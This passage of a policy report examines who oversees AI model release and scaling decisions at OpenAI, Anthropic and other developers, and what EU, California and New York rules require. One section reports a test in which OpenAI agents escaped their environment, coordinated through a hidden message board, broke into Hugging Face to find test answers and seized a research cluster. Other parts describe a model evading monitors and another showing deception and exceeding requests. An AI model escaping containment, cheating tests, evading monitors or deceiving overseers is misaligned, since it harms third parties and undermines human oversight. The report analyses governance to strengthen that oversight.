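Paragraph 13 requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. Paragraph 14 required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least one more director who does not sit on the company's board.

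Set against the ladder of rights from the start of the report, the agreement looks like this:

| Right | What the California agreement guarantees |
|---|---|
| Notice | Nothing separate; the chair learns of decisions through the company board's business |
| Papers | The chair receives what the company shares with its board |
| Attendance | The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees |
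| Speech | No stated right |
| Recorded objection | No stated right |
| Escalation | The chair sits on the Foundation's board, which can remove the company's directors |
| Approval right | Approval of company actions on safety and security, and power to halt a release |

The missing rights to speak and to record an objection matter less to someone who can refuse approval, but they would matter for any decision that turned out not to require that approval.

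The agreement seems fairly durable, since neither side can end it alone and a San Francisco court would settle disputes. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority but doesn't need consent to make them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments, including the same observer rights and power to halt releases.

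### Facts that never reach the board

The chair's information right has an important gap because it covers only what the company's board receives. If engineers notice a warning sign and tell only their manager, paragraph 10 does not require OpenAI to tell the chair.

The attendance right has the same limit. It covers meetings of the board and its committees, but most of the detailed safety work happens below board level. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, assesses whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient under the Preparedness Framework, the safety policy OpenAI introduced in 2023. The California agreement does not entitle the committee's chair to attend the group's meetings or see its working papers.

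The committee has other ways to get information. In mid-2026 every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the other committee members could inspect the company's records as directors, which an observer has no right to do. Under paragraph 13, the Foundation can also ask for access to the company's employees. But to use either option, the committee must know roughly what it is looking for.

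### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence of how the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial on 12 May 2026. The advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and Encode quote the transcript in Not For Private Gain (2026), their review of OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general. Kolter said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee's requests for more information before its final review also delayed the model. He said the committee had met no pushback.

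A bank's risk officer who has not received the papers for a deal must either stay quiet or object without evidence, and the deal can go ahead either way. If a release has to wait for the committee's final review, unanswered questions delay it, so the people who want the release have a strong incentive to supply missing data. An approval right can therefore improve a reviewer's information even if the reviewer never refuses anything. The four-link model omits this effect, so it probably understates the value of holding both rights.

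Kolter's quoted testimony does not specify which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI changed as a result. The number of releases the committee had reviewed is also not public, so there is no way to tell whether two formal delays is a high or low number.

Kolter was describing his own committee's work at a trial where OpenAI benefited from showing that its nonprofit still had real control. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asked for delays only when they had doubts of their own. Still, this is sworn testimony from the person in charge, which is better evidence than any available on the powers of the earlier Deployment Safety Board.

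In a Fortune (2025) interview, Kolter said the committee's concerns covered the whole range of safety and security issues raised by widely used AI, not only "existential" ones. These issues range from models that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. The committee had four members at the time.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its internal tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safeguards switched off. The agents went to Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

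The chronology below comes mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The entry for 27 June and the date testing resumed come from LASST and Encode.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began leaving messages for one another during training | No known response |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw messages and forbidden internet access |
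| 27 June | Had just gained administrator access to an internal service | Responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | The security team opened an incident and began repairs |
| 7–8 July | Regained internet access and rebuilt their message board | OpenAI resumed its cyberattack tests |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
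| 16 July | Continued their activity | Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI had not linked it to its own models |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to stop the test and trace the attack |

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. By then it was regularly briefing the committee on its new security controls, according to OpenAI (2026). Three days later, a company spokesperson said the committee was overseeing the investigation (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also planned to take the finished review to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

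All of those contacts came after the attack. LASST and Encode wrote in September that it was not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led to the attack.

The committee's part-time directors probably did not know about the message board, since the people repairing the damage did not. OpenAI says that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to the leaders responsible" for handling the 5 July incident, although another team had seen the activity more than a month earlier.

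The committee's rights would have been hard to use even without that problem. The main model was for internal research, so there was no release to halt. The approval right might have covered the decision to resume testing, but somebody would first have had to recognise that the decision needed the committee's consent. Staff opened the incident on a Sunday, and testing had resumed by the Tuesday.

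If only 10% of quick internal decisions like this one reached the reviewer, instead of the 95% assumed in the illustrative model, the chance of averting a danger would drop from 46% to about 5%, even with an approval right.

A notice rule might have helped more, since about six weeks passed between the first sightings in late May and the attack on Hugging Face. But it would need a simple trigger. The three-day deadline for American hospitals starts only once the hospital confirms an event. A similar rule might never have taken effect at OpenAI, because staff had seen the agents' behaviour without understanding how serious it was. A duty to report any unauthorised internet access would not have required them to judge its importance.

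Some decisions were also much better suited to a committee than a choice made during an outage. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run those monitors on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A committee could not have matched the monitors' speed once the attack had begun, but directors could have asked months earlier which tests ran without monitoring, and why.

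OpenAI has since said it is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Like an approval right, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI's description of these rules does not mention the committee, so the directors may still hear about an incident only if someone decides to tell them.

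### How OpenAI and its critics see the failure

LASST and Encode think the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. They cite the sightings in May, the advice in June to let the test continue, and an OpenAI employee's remark that "related incidents have been happening for a while." Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, called OpenAI's failure to act more drastically "reckless" and complained that the company had redacted important details from its report.

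OpenAI accepts much of this. It says the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signals should have led to a faster response. In its defence, it says that it had tested the isolated environment and that the agents escaped by combining previously unknown software flaws. It also believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack.

The critics have the better argument about the warnings. OpenAI may not have known about the first flaw in May, but by early July it had evidence that its agents were breaking out, and it restarted the tests within days.

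Their argument is weaker when they question whether the company's directors put the mission first, as paragraph 8 requires. There is no public evidence that the directors knew about the problem before the attack, and they can't have improperly weighed a danger nobody had told them about. This also exposes a weakness in paragraph 8, which governs how directors reason and so has no effect on decisions that never reach them.

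LASST and Encode also doubt that the committee has the resources to do its job. Its members are part-time directors. The Foundation has hired people to give out grants, but the two groups found no public sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the Foundation had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization."

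The two groups rate the company as "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to provide resources, but this may blame the wrong party. Under paragraph 13, the Foundation's board has the final say on what support it reasonably needs, so if the committee has no staff, the board may not have asked for any. The more serious problem is that nearly everyone who would have to demand resources from the company also sits on the company's board.

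These criticisms come from groups that called the restructuring "a major loss for the public", so the groups were unlikely to judge OpenAI generously. They still credit OpenAI where they see evidence, and they rate it compliant on the committee's power to halt releases because of Kolter's testimony.

### A second observer

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and he later evaluated advanced models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation says he will also be a non-voting observer on the company's board, the second after Kolter. He is keeping his government post but will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

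His appointment appears to satisfy the promise of a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. LASST and Encode had listed that promise as unfulfilled, but they wrote before he joined. A small doubt remains because the California agreement refers to a "current" Foundation director, which might mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025. Delaware's version requires only that two directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board.

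Christiano's expertise could matter more than his extra seat. A director who has tested advanced models is more likely to know which questions to ask about monitoring a training run. He also seems willing to disagree with management. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, stressing that these estimates were subjective. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

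Christiano's rights as an observer may be weaker than Kolter's. The California agreement guarantees attendance and information only to the committee's chair, and the Foundation's announcement does not describe what Christiano will receive.

### Who slowed Astra and shelved its successor

Soon after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI slowed work on a different model, Astra. It announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyberattack capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

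After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The pause lasted two weeks. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold longer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. OpenAI also confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level but judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

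These scaling decisions show that OpenAI was willing to delay training as well as releases. But OpenAI does not say that the committee ordered the pauses or approved the restart. The framework may have done more than the committee to bring about the August slowdown. When a rule requires a pause once a model may have reached a given level, the reviewer doesn't have to persuade anyone to pause.

LASST and Encode point out a flaw in this part of the framework. OpenAI had intended to update it before any model reached the critical level, so it had never specified the safeguards such a model would need. When Astra reached that level, OpenAI had to devise them while the release was waiting. A committee reviewing those safeguards would have had no earlier standard to compare them with, and would have relied more on management's account of what was sufficient.

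The evidence on Astra was also mixed. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to. Kolter's testimony implies that major models go to the committee for a final review, so the committee probably saw this evidence and allowed the release. OpenAI has not published its reasons.

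On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was too willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Internal testing revealed the problems, and OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

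It is not public whether the committee, the Safety Advisory Group or management made that decision. OpenAI gave up a stronger model a few weeks before its launch, so somebody's safety objection clearly carried weight. But this isn't evidence of the committee's power, because the committee may have refused its consent, executives may have expected a refusal and dropped the model, or the committee may have had nothing to do with it.

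Cancelling a release also doesn't determine how a company may use the model internally. Jain said OpenAI wanted its model development to be safe whether "that's in the company, or when we ship it to users". OpenAI has begun to build checks for models inside the company. Astra had to pass an alignment test before staff could use it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the same day as the cancellation, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run."

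That would fix part of the problem with scaling decisions, because a run that now continues by default would need a written document that a reviewer could read. The committee would benefit only if it had a right to receive the document before the run continued. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigations, and the company says it is still working on a framework to turn them into rules.

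### Whether staff can reach the committee

A committee that depends on managers for its briefings needs employees who are willing to contradict those managers. That willingness became harder to count on in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They wrote to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group the following week. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the abrupt dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

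Their letter gives one side of a dispute. They deny leaking information to the press and say their contacts with outside organisations followed the company's norms at the time. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he had been discussing with board members how to keep advanced models easy to monitor. If so, at least some researchers could speak to directors outside formal briefings.

A dismissal's effect on other employees depends only partly on who was right. Employees who are unsure what led to it may avoid anything that resembles a possible cause, including a frank conversation with a director. The California agreement gives employees no explicit right to approach the committee and no protection if they do.

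Outside assessors could be another source of facts for the committee. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These assessors don't depend on OpenAI for promotion, and they can examine systems that part-time directors could not test themselves. Their work would help the committee most if they could report to it directly, without first agreeing their findings with the executives whose plans are under review.

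The public has fewer ways to check on the committee. Paragraph 17 of the California agreement requires the company to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. It had not published one by September 2026, when LASST and Encode asked it to use the first report to explain how the committee learned of the summer's incidents and when the committee had required safeguards or delays. They also wanted to see the contract that gives the committee its approval right. That contract should show whether OpenAI needs the committee's consent to train a model or only to release one.

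## What other AI developers and new AI laws guarantee

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its own detailed rules on who approves its decisions, but it can change them. The frameworks that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI published in 2025 are vaguer. New laws in the European Union, California and New York make developers explain how they govern risk. None of these policies or laws explicitly guarantees a safety reviewer a place at the meeting where a company decides to train or release a model.

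### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks dates from 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires the company to have a Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who puts the policy into practice. The officer approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions", so the role covers scaling decisions as well as releases. It is less certain that OpenAI's safety committee has any power over training. Anthropic's officer also reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, and this review might catch a problem like Microsoft's test in India.

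This is an approval right, the strongest kind of right, but the officer shares it with the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Together they make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. It also has no rules on who appoints the officer, who can dismiss them or who sets their pay. The OCC standards for American national banks cover all of these points.

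The officer may also run part of the business. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to sideline than a hired risk manager, and a scientist who builds the models can judge the evidence about them. But a research chief who approves training runs is partly reviewing his own work, an overlap that the OCC standards forbid at banks.

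The officer now has fewer fixed rules to apply. Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 replaced that promise with company plans and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

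The change makes the officer's job harder, though the argument about competitors may be correct. OpenAI was following a fixed rule when it slowed work on Astra, whereas the officer at Anthropic more often has to persuade the chief executive.

### What Anthropic's board and Trust learn

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Its experts draft the report, other staff criticise it, and the draft and comments go to the chief executive and the officer. After both have approved the report, they must promptly send it, the comments and their decisions to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

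The directors therefore receive good papers, but usually after the decision. The staff comments are the closest thing in the policy to a recorded objection, because the directors see them even if the executives reject them. A bank director reading a risk officer's quarterly report also usually gets the information after the decision, and may not see the dissenting comments.

There is one important exception, which applies when AI companies together are creating a high level of risk and Anthropic argues that its own model adds little because competitors have similar ones. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as an additional oversight commitment for special cases. The requirement is well placed, since a company could use "others will do it anyway" to justify almost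 anything. Its weak point is deciding when it applies, because the executives write the argument and the policy does not name anyone else to judge how much it mattered.

In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy gave the Trust the right to receive regular briefings, request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, but it does not need the Trust's consent.

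At least 200 Anthropic employees must also receive the full Risk Report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with few redactions. Before July 2026 all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the full report, but Anthropic narrowed this because some of the material was highly sensitive and the company was growing. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and any complaint about the officer must also go to a board member. But this channel is for breaches, and an engineer who thinks a properly approved model is too dangerous has no stated right to take the matter to the board.

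Information about internal use can come even later. A Risk Report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. A model that staff started using just after the first report's cut-off might not appear in a report for about seven months. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner if it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed. However, it has 30 days from that decision to do so, and the model is already in use by then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on review before internal deployment, but the policy does not guarantee the board, the Trust or any outside reviewer a role in that review.

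### Who controls the people who control the officer

In October 2026, Anthropic filed a preliminary prospectus to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a single special share would give the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the Trust would elect most of the directors. The Trust could therefore replace most of the directors if the board approved reckless plans. But Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees could overrule the Trust by voting together. He considers the Trust a good governance body but not a safety body.

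Before the share sale, the Trust could elect four of the seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) records that one of those seats was empty in October. The chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie, so if the board had split three to three over a Risk Report, he could have cast the deciding vote on a document he had already approved. The Trust would still have had to agree separately. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public, so outsiders cannot check exactly how shareholders could change or dissolve it.

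The filing also showed how much depends on who decides that a threshold has been crossed. One threshold in the policy concerns AI research that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that an amendment of 10 November announced that Anthropic had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on what it expected from future models. The day before, the company had written in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

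As Zinner points out, both can be true. The difference matters because the policy requires outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold and the public version leaves out important information. A finding about the company's overall progress alone may not trigger that requirement, though the Trust could still ask for a review.

Like OpenAI's company, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Experts cited in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) said Anthropic's filing leaves the company wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

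On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Pausing sales costs the company money, but it does not show that the officer or the Trust has power, because a chief executive can pause releases voluntarily. A pause in general release also does not stop a company from training models or using them internally. Anthropic plans a separate policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*).

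### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other four developers published frameworks in 2025 that are much less specific about people. They may have changed some terms since, because California now requires large developers to review their frameworks every year.

In February 2025 Google DeepMind named three internal councils, including its AGI Safety Council, that could approve the response when a model neared a dangerous capability. In September it extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. That was an approval right over one kind of scaling decision, but Google did not say who sits on the councils, how they vote or whether a member who objects can go to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

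At Microsoft, executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on a high-risk model. They receive the test results and a written recommendation with the case for deployment. This is a fairly good information right, but it belongs to the decision-makers. The staff who ran the tests can report concerns anonymously, but they have no stated right to be present when the executives discuss the results.

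Under Meta's framework, a leadership team decided whether to approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Meta also committed to stop developing any model that reached the framework's highest risk level. xAI planned to name "risk owners" for particular dangers but did not say who would approve a release.

Google, Meta and xAI made a further promise on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

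- controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems

For a company that had no such committee, the accord would create a useful information right, and it covers training as well as release. The committee oversees controls and repairs, but the accord does not give it a say in whether a particular model goes ahead. The accord creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it morally binding.

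### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a safety chapter that applies to the most capable of them. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

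The chapter asks companies to assign responsibility for severe risks at every level, from the board down. A company can meet this commitment by separating four jobs:

| Job | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Oversee how the company manages risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Own the risks | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitor the work on risk | At least one executive who does not run research or products |
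| Assure the board that the system works | Internal audit or an equivalent, with outside help where appropriate |

The executive who monitors risk has a role similar to that of a bank's chief risk officer. A chief science officer would not qualify, so a company that put one in charge of safety approvals would need to appoint someone else to this role or meet the commitment another way.

Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. Risk staff should have enough independence to make unbiased assessments, and employees should be able to challenge decisions. These terms do more than a seat in a meeting would to address the Challenger problem, in which nobody had assembled the data. But they are so general that a reviewer who received a 300-page file the night before a release would find it hard to prove that the company had broken them.

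A signatory must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, explaining how the company decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. A company that ignored its evaluators would therefore have to explain that choice to a regulator. The chapter does not require the risk executive or an evaluator to be present when the company decides.

### California and New York

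California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk.

The framework that California requires must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. One is its internal governance practices for making sure that it carries out the rest. Another is how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards as part of a decision to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Most company policies treat internal use less fully. The company chooses the reviewers, so a framework under which the chief executive reviews the evidence alone could comply.

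SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, and whether the company follows its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. If the law had existed when Altman reportedly overstated how many GPT-4 changes the safety reviewers had approved, it might have applied, though lawyers could dispute whether the ban covers a private briefing to directors.

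The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A company may not punish such an employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the disclosure, and report disclosures every quarter to their officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in the disclosure.

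This form of escalation is probably the strongest right that California gives a safety reviewer. It guarantees that a warning reaches the directors without relying on the manager it concerns. But a quarterly report would be too slow for a case like the Hugging Face attack.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature amended it in 2026, and it now closely follows California's law. It applies from January 2027. Large developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no immediate threat to life. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator, to oversee developers and write further rules. That office could one day set detailed requirements for who attends deployment decisions.

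The amendments removed a stronger provision in the original bill, which would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have given a reviewer's objection much more weight, because directors who overrode the objection might have been breaking the law rather than just accepting a business risk.

### When a published promise becomes enforceable

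A voluntary promise can become a legal duty in California once a company puts it in its SB 53 framework. If a framework guarantees that the head of safety testing will attend every meeting that approves a release, and the company holds one without her, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million. If the company also announced that it followed its framework, that statement could be a separate violation.

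The company can avoid this by changing the promise first. It has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so the public might not learn that the guarantee was gone until after the meeting. The head of testing could not sue to be let back into the meeting, because only the attorney general can enforce this part of the Act.

Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and covers SB 53 compliance in a separate framework, first published in December 2025. California may therefore be unable to enforce a duty that appears only in the voluntary policy. A false claim about how the company is managing risk under that policy could still break the law.

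The maximum penalties differ widely. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so it took in the equivalent of California's maximum penalty for one violation about every eight minutes. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue under the AI Act, which would be about $2 billion for a company with revenue of $16.8 billion every quarter. But the Commission enforces the Act, not each commitment in a company's framework, so a broken promise about attendance would matter mainly as evidence that the company was managing its risks badly.

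If an AI developer sells shares to the public, investors can sue over a materially false statement in its prospectus, including one about who approves a model. Courts usually treat broad aspirations, such as a pledge to develop AI responsibly, as too vague to support a claim. Precise promises are easier to enforce, so a company's lawyers have a reason to keep its promises vague.

The table compares the five developers. The entries for the last four come from their 2025 frameworks, and "not public" means the answer is not in the framework.

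| Developer | Who reviews | Presence at the decision | Guaranteed information | Objections | Who can change the rule | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, with the chief executive | Implied by the officer's approval role | Officer gets the Risk Report before approval; board and Trust usually get it after | Staff comments go to board and Trust; no rule if officer and chief executive disagree | Board, after consulting the Trust | California, for terms in its state framework; EU, under the AI Act |
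| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | Not public | Safety case for a model that reaches a threshold | Not public | Not public | As above |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or delegates | Not public for testing staff | Test results and a written recommendation, for the executives | Anonymous reporting; no recorded dissent | Company, after review by its chief responsible AI officer | As above |
| Meta | Leadership team | Not public | Risk assessment, for the leadership team | Not public | Not public | As above, though Meta has not signed the EU code |
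| xAI | "Risk owners"; final approver not public | Not public | Not public | Anonymous reporting; no recorded dissent | Not public | As above |

Of the five developers, only Anthropic's published rules give a named officer the right to approve both training and release. But the officer's attendance is only implied, and their independence depends on who holds the post and on the chief executive.

### Outside evaluators

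Companies have also begun to let outside evaluators observe their work internally. Until recently, an outside evaluator often received the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before release, and too narrow, because much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator cannot see by testing the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo does this kind of work and would gain from more access, but the Hugging Face attack, which arose in internal testing, supports its case.

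In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors the following month.

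Embedded evaluators may get closer to an attendance right than most of the companies' own safety staff. They can follow how the company decides to build and release its models, and can question staff directly, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Following a decision might mean attending the meeting or only reading about it afterwards. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no agreed standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. The company remains responsible for the safety of its models and has not announced any right for evaluators to vote on or delay a release.

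The terms on publication are clearer. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can remove confidential facts. For an earlier assessment, described in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the missing material was important to its findings. This is a sensible compromise because it protects trade secrets and still lets METR tell readers when important evidence has been removed.

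In that assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-assisted research. METR had seen enough private data to publicly challenge the company on a central judgement. However, it published on 5 November, 113 days after the date it was assessing. Anthropic's policy generally allows for this delay. When the company commissions a full outside review, reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, and by then the executives have normally approved it. The company says it will try to have such reviews finished before the board considers the report.

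Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot hold Anthropic to account at all, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and some of its people, by METR's own account, have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or a family member, partner or housemate who works there, but not reviewers who have friends there.

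Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges is right that this overstates METR's power, since a bank cannot send its supervisors away. But even legal authority is not always enough. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had it and still did not get the bank to fix its problems in time. METR's power comes from publicity, which works best when a company cares about its reputation and the public can understand the dispute.

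### Government institutes

The British and American governments each have an institute that tests advanced models. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, under an earlier name, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

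The two institutes used early access that autumn to jointly test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They looked at the models' abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and shared their findings with the developers before release. Government testers can bring knowledge that a company lacks, especially about weapons, and they don't depend on AI companies for their income.

Neither institute takes part in the release decision. The British one has described itself as a secondary check, not a regulator, and leaves the decision to the developer. Both cautioned that their joint tests did not establish whether a model was safe. The American agreements were voluntary, so a developer in a hurry could offer less time or an earlier version of the model without breaking a law. An institute in that position gets notice and some information, but it cannot require anyone to read its results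 before the launch.

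## Writing the rights for model release and scaling decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives data protection officers a right to take part in decisions. Since 2018 it has required public bodies, and companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint one of these internal reviewers. The officers' experience shows which details a similar rule for AI developers would have to specify.

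### The data protection officer

Article 38, *Position of the data protection officer*, requires an organisation to involve its officer "properly and in a timely manner" in every issue that relates to the protection of personal data. The organisation must give the officer the resources and access the job needs. It may not tell the officer what conclusions to reach, and may not dismiss or penalise them for doing the work. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

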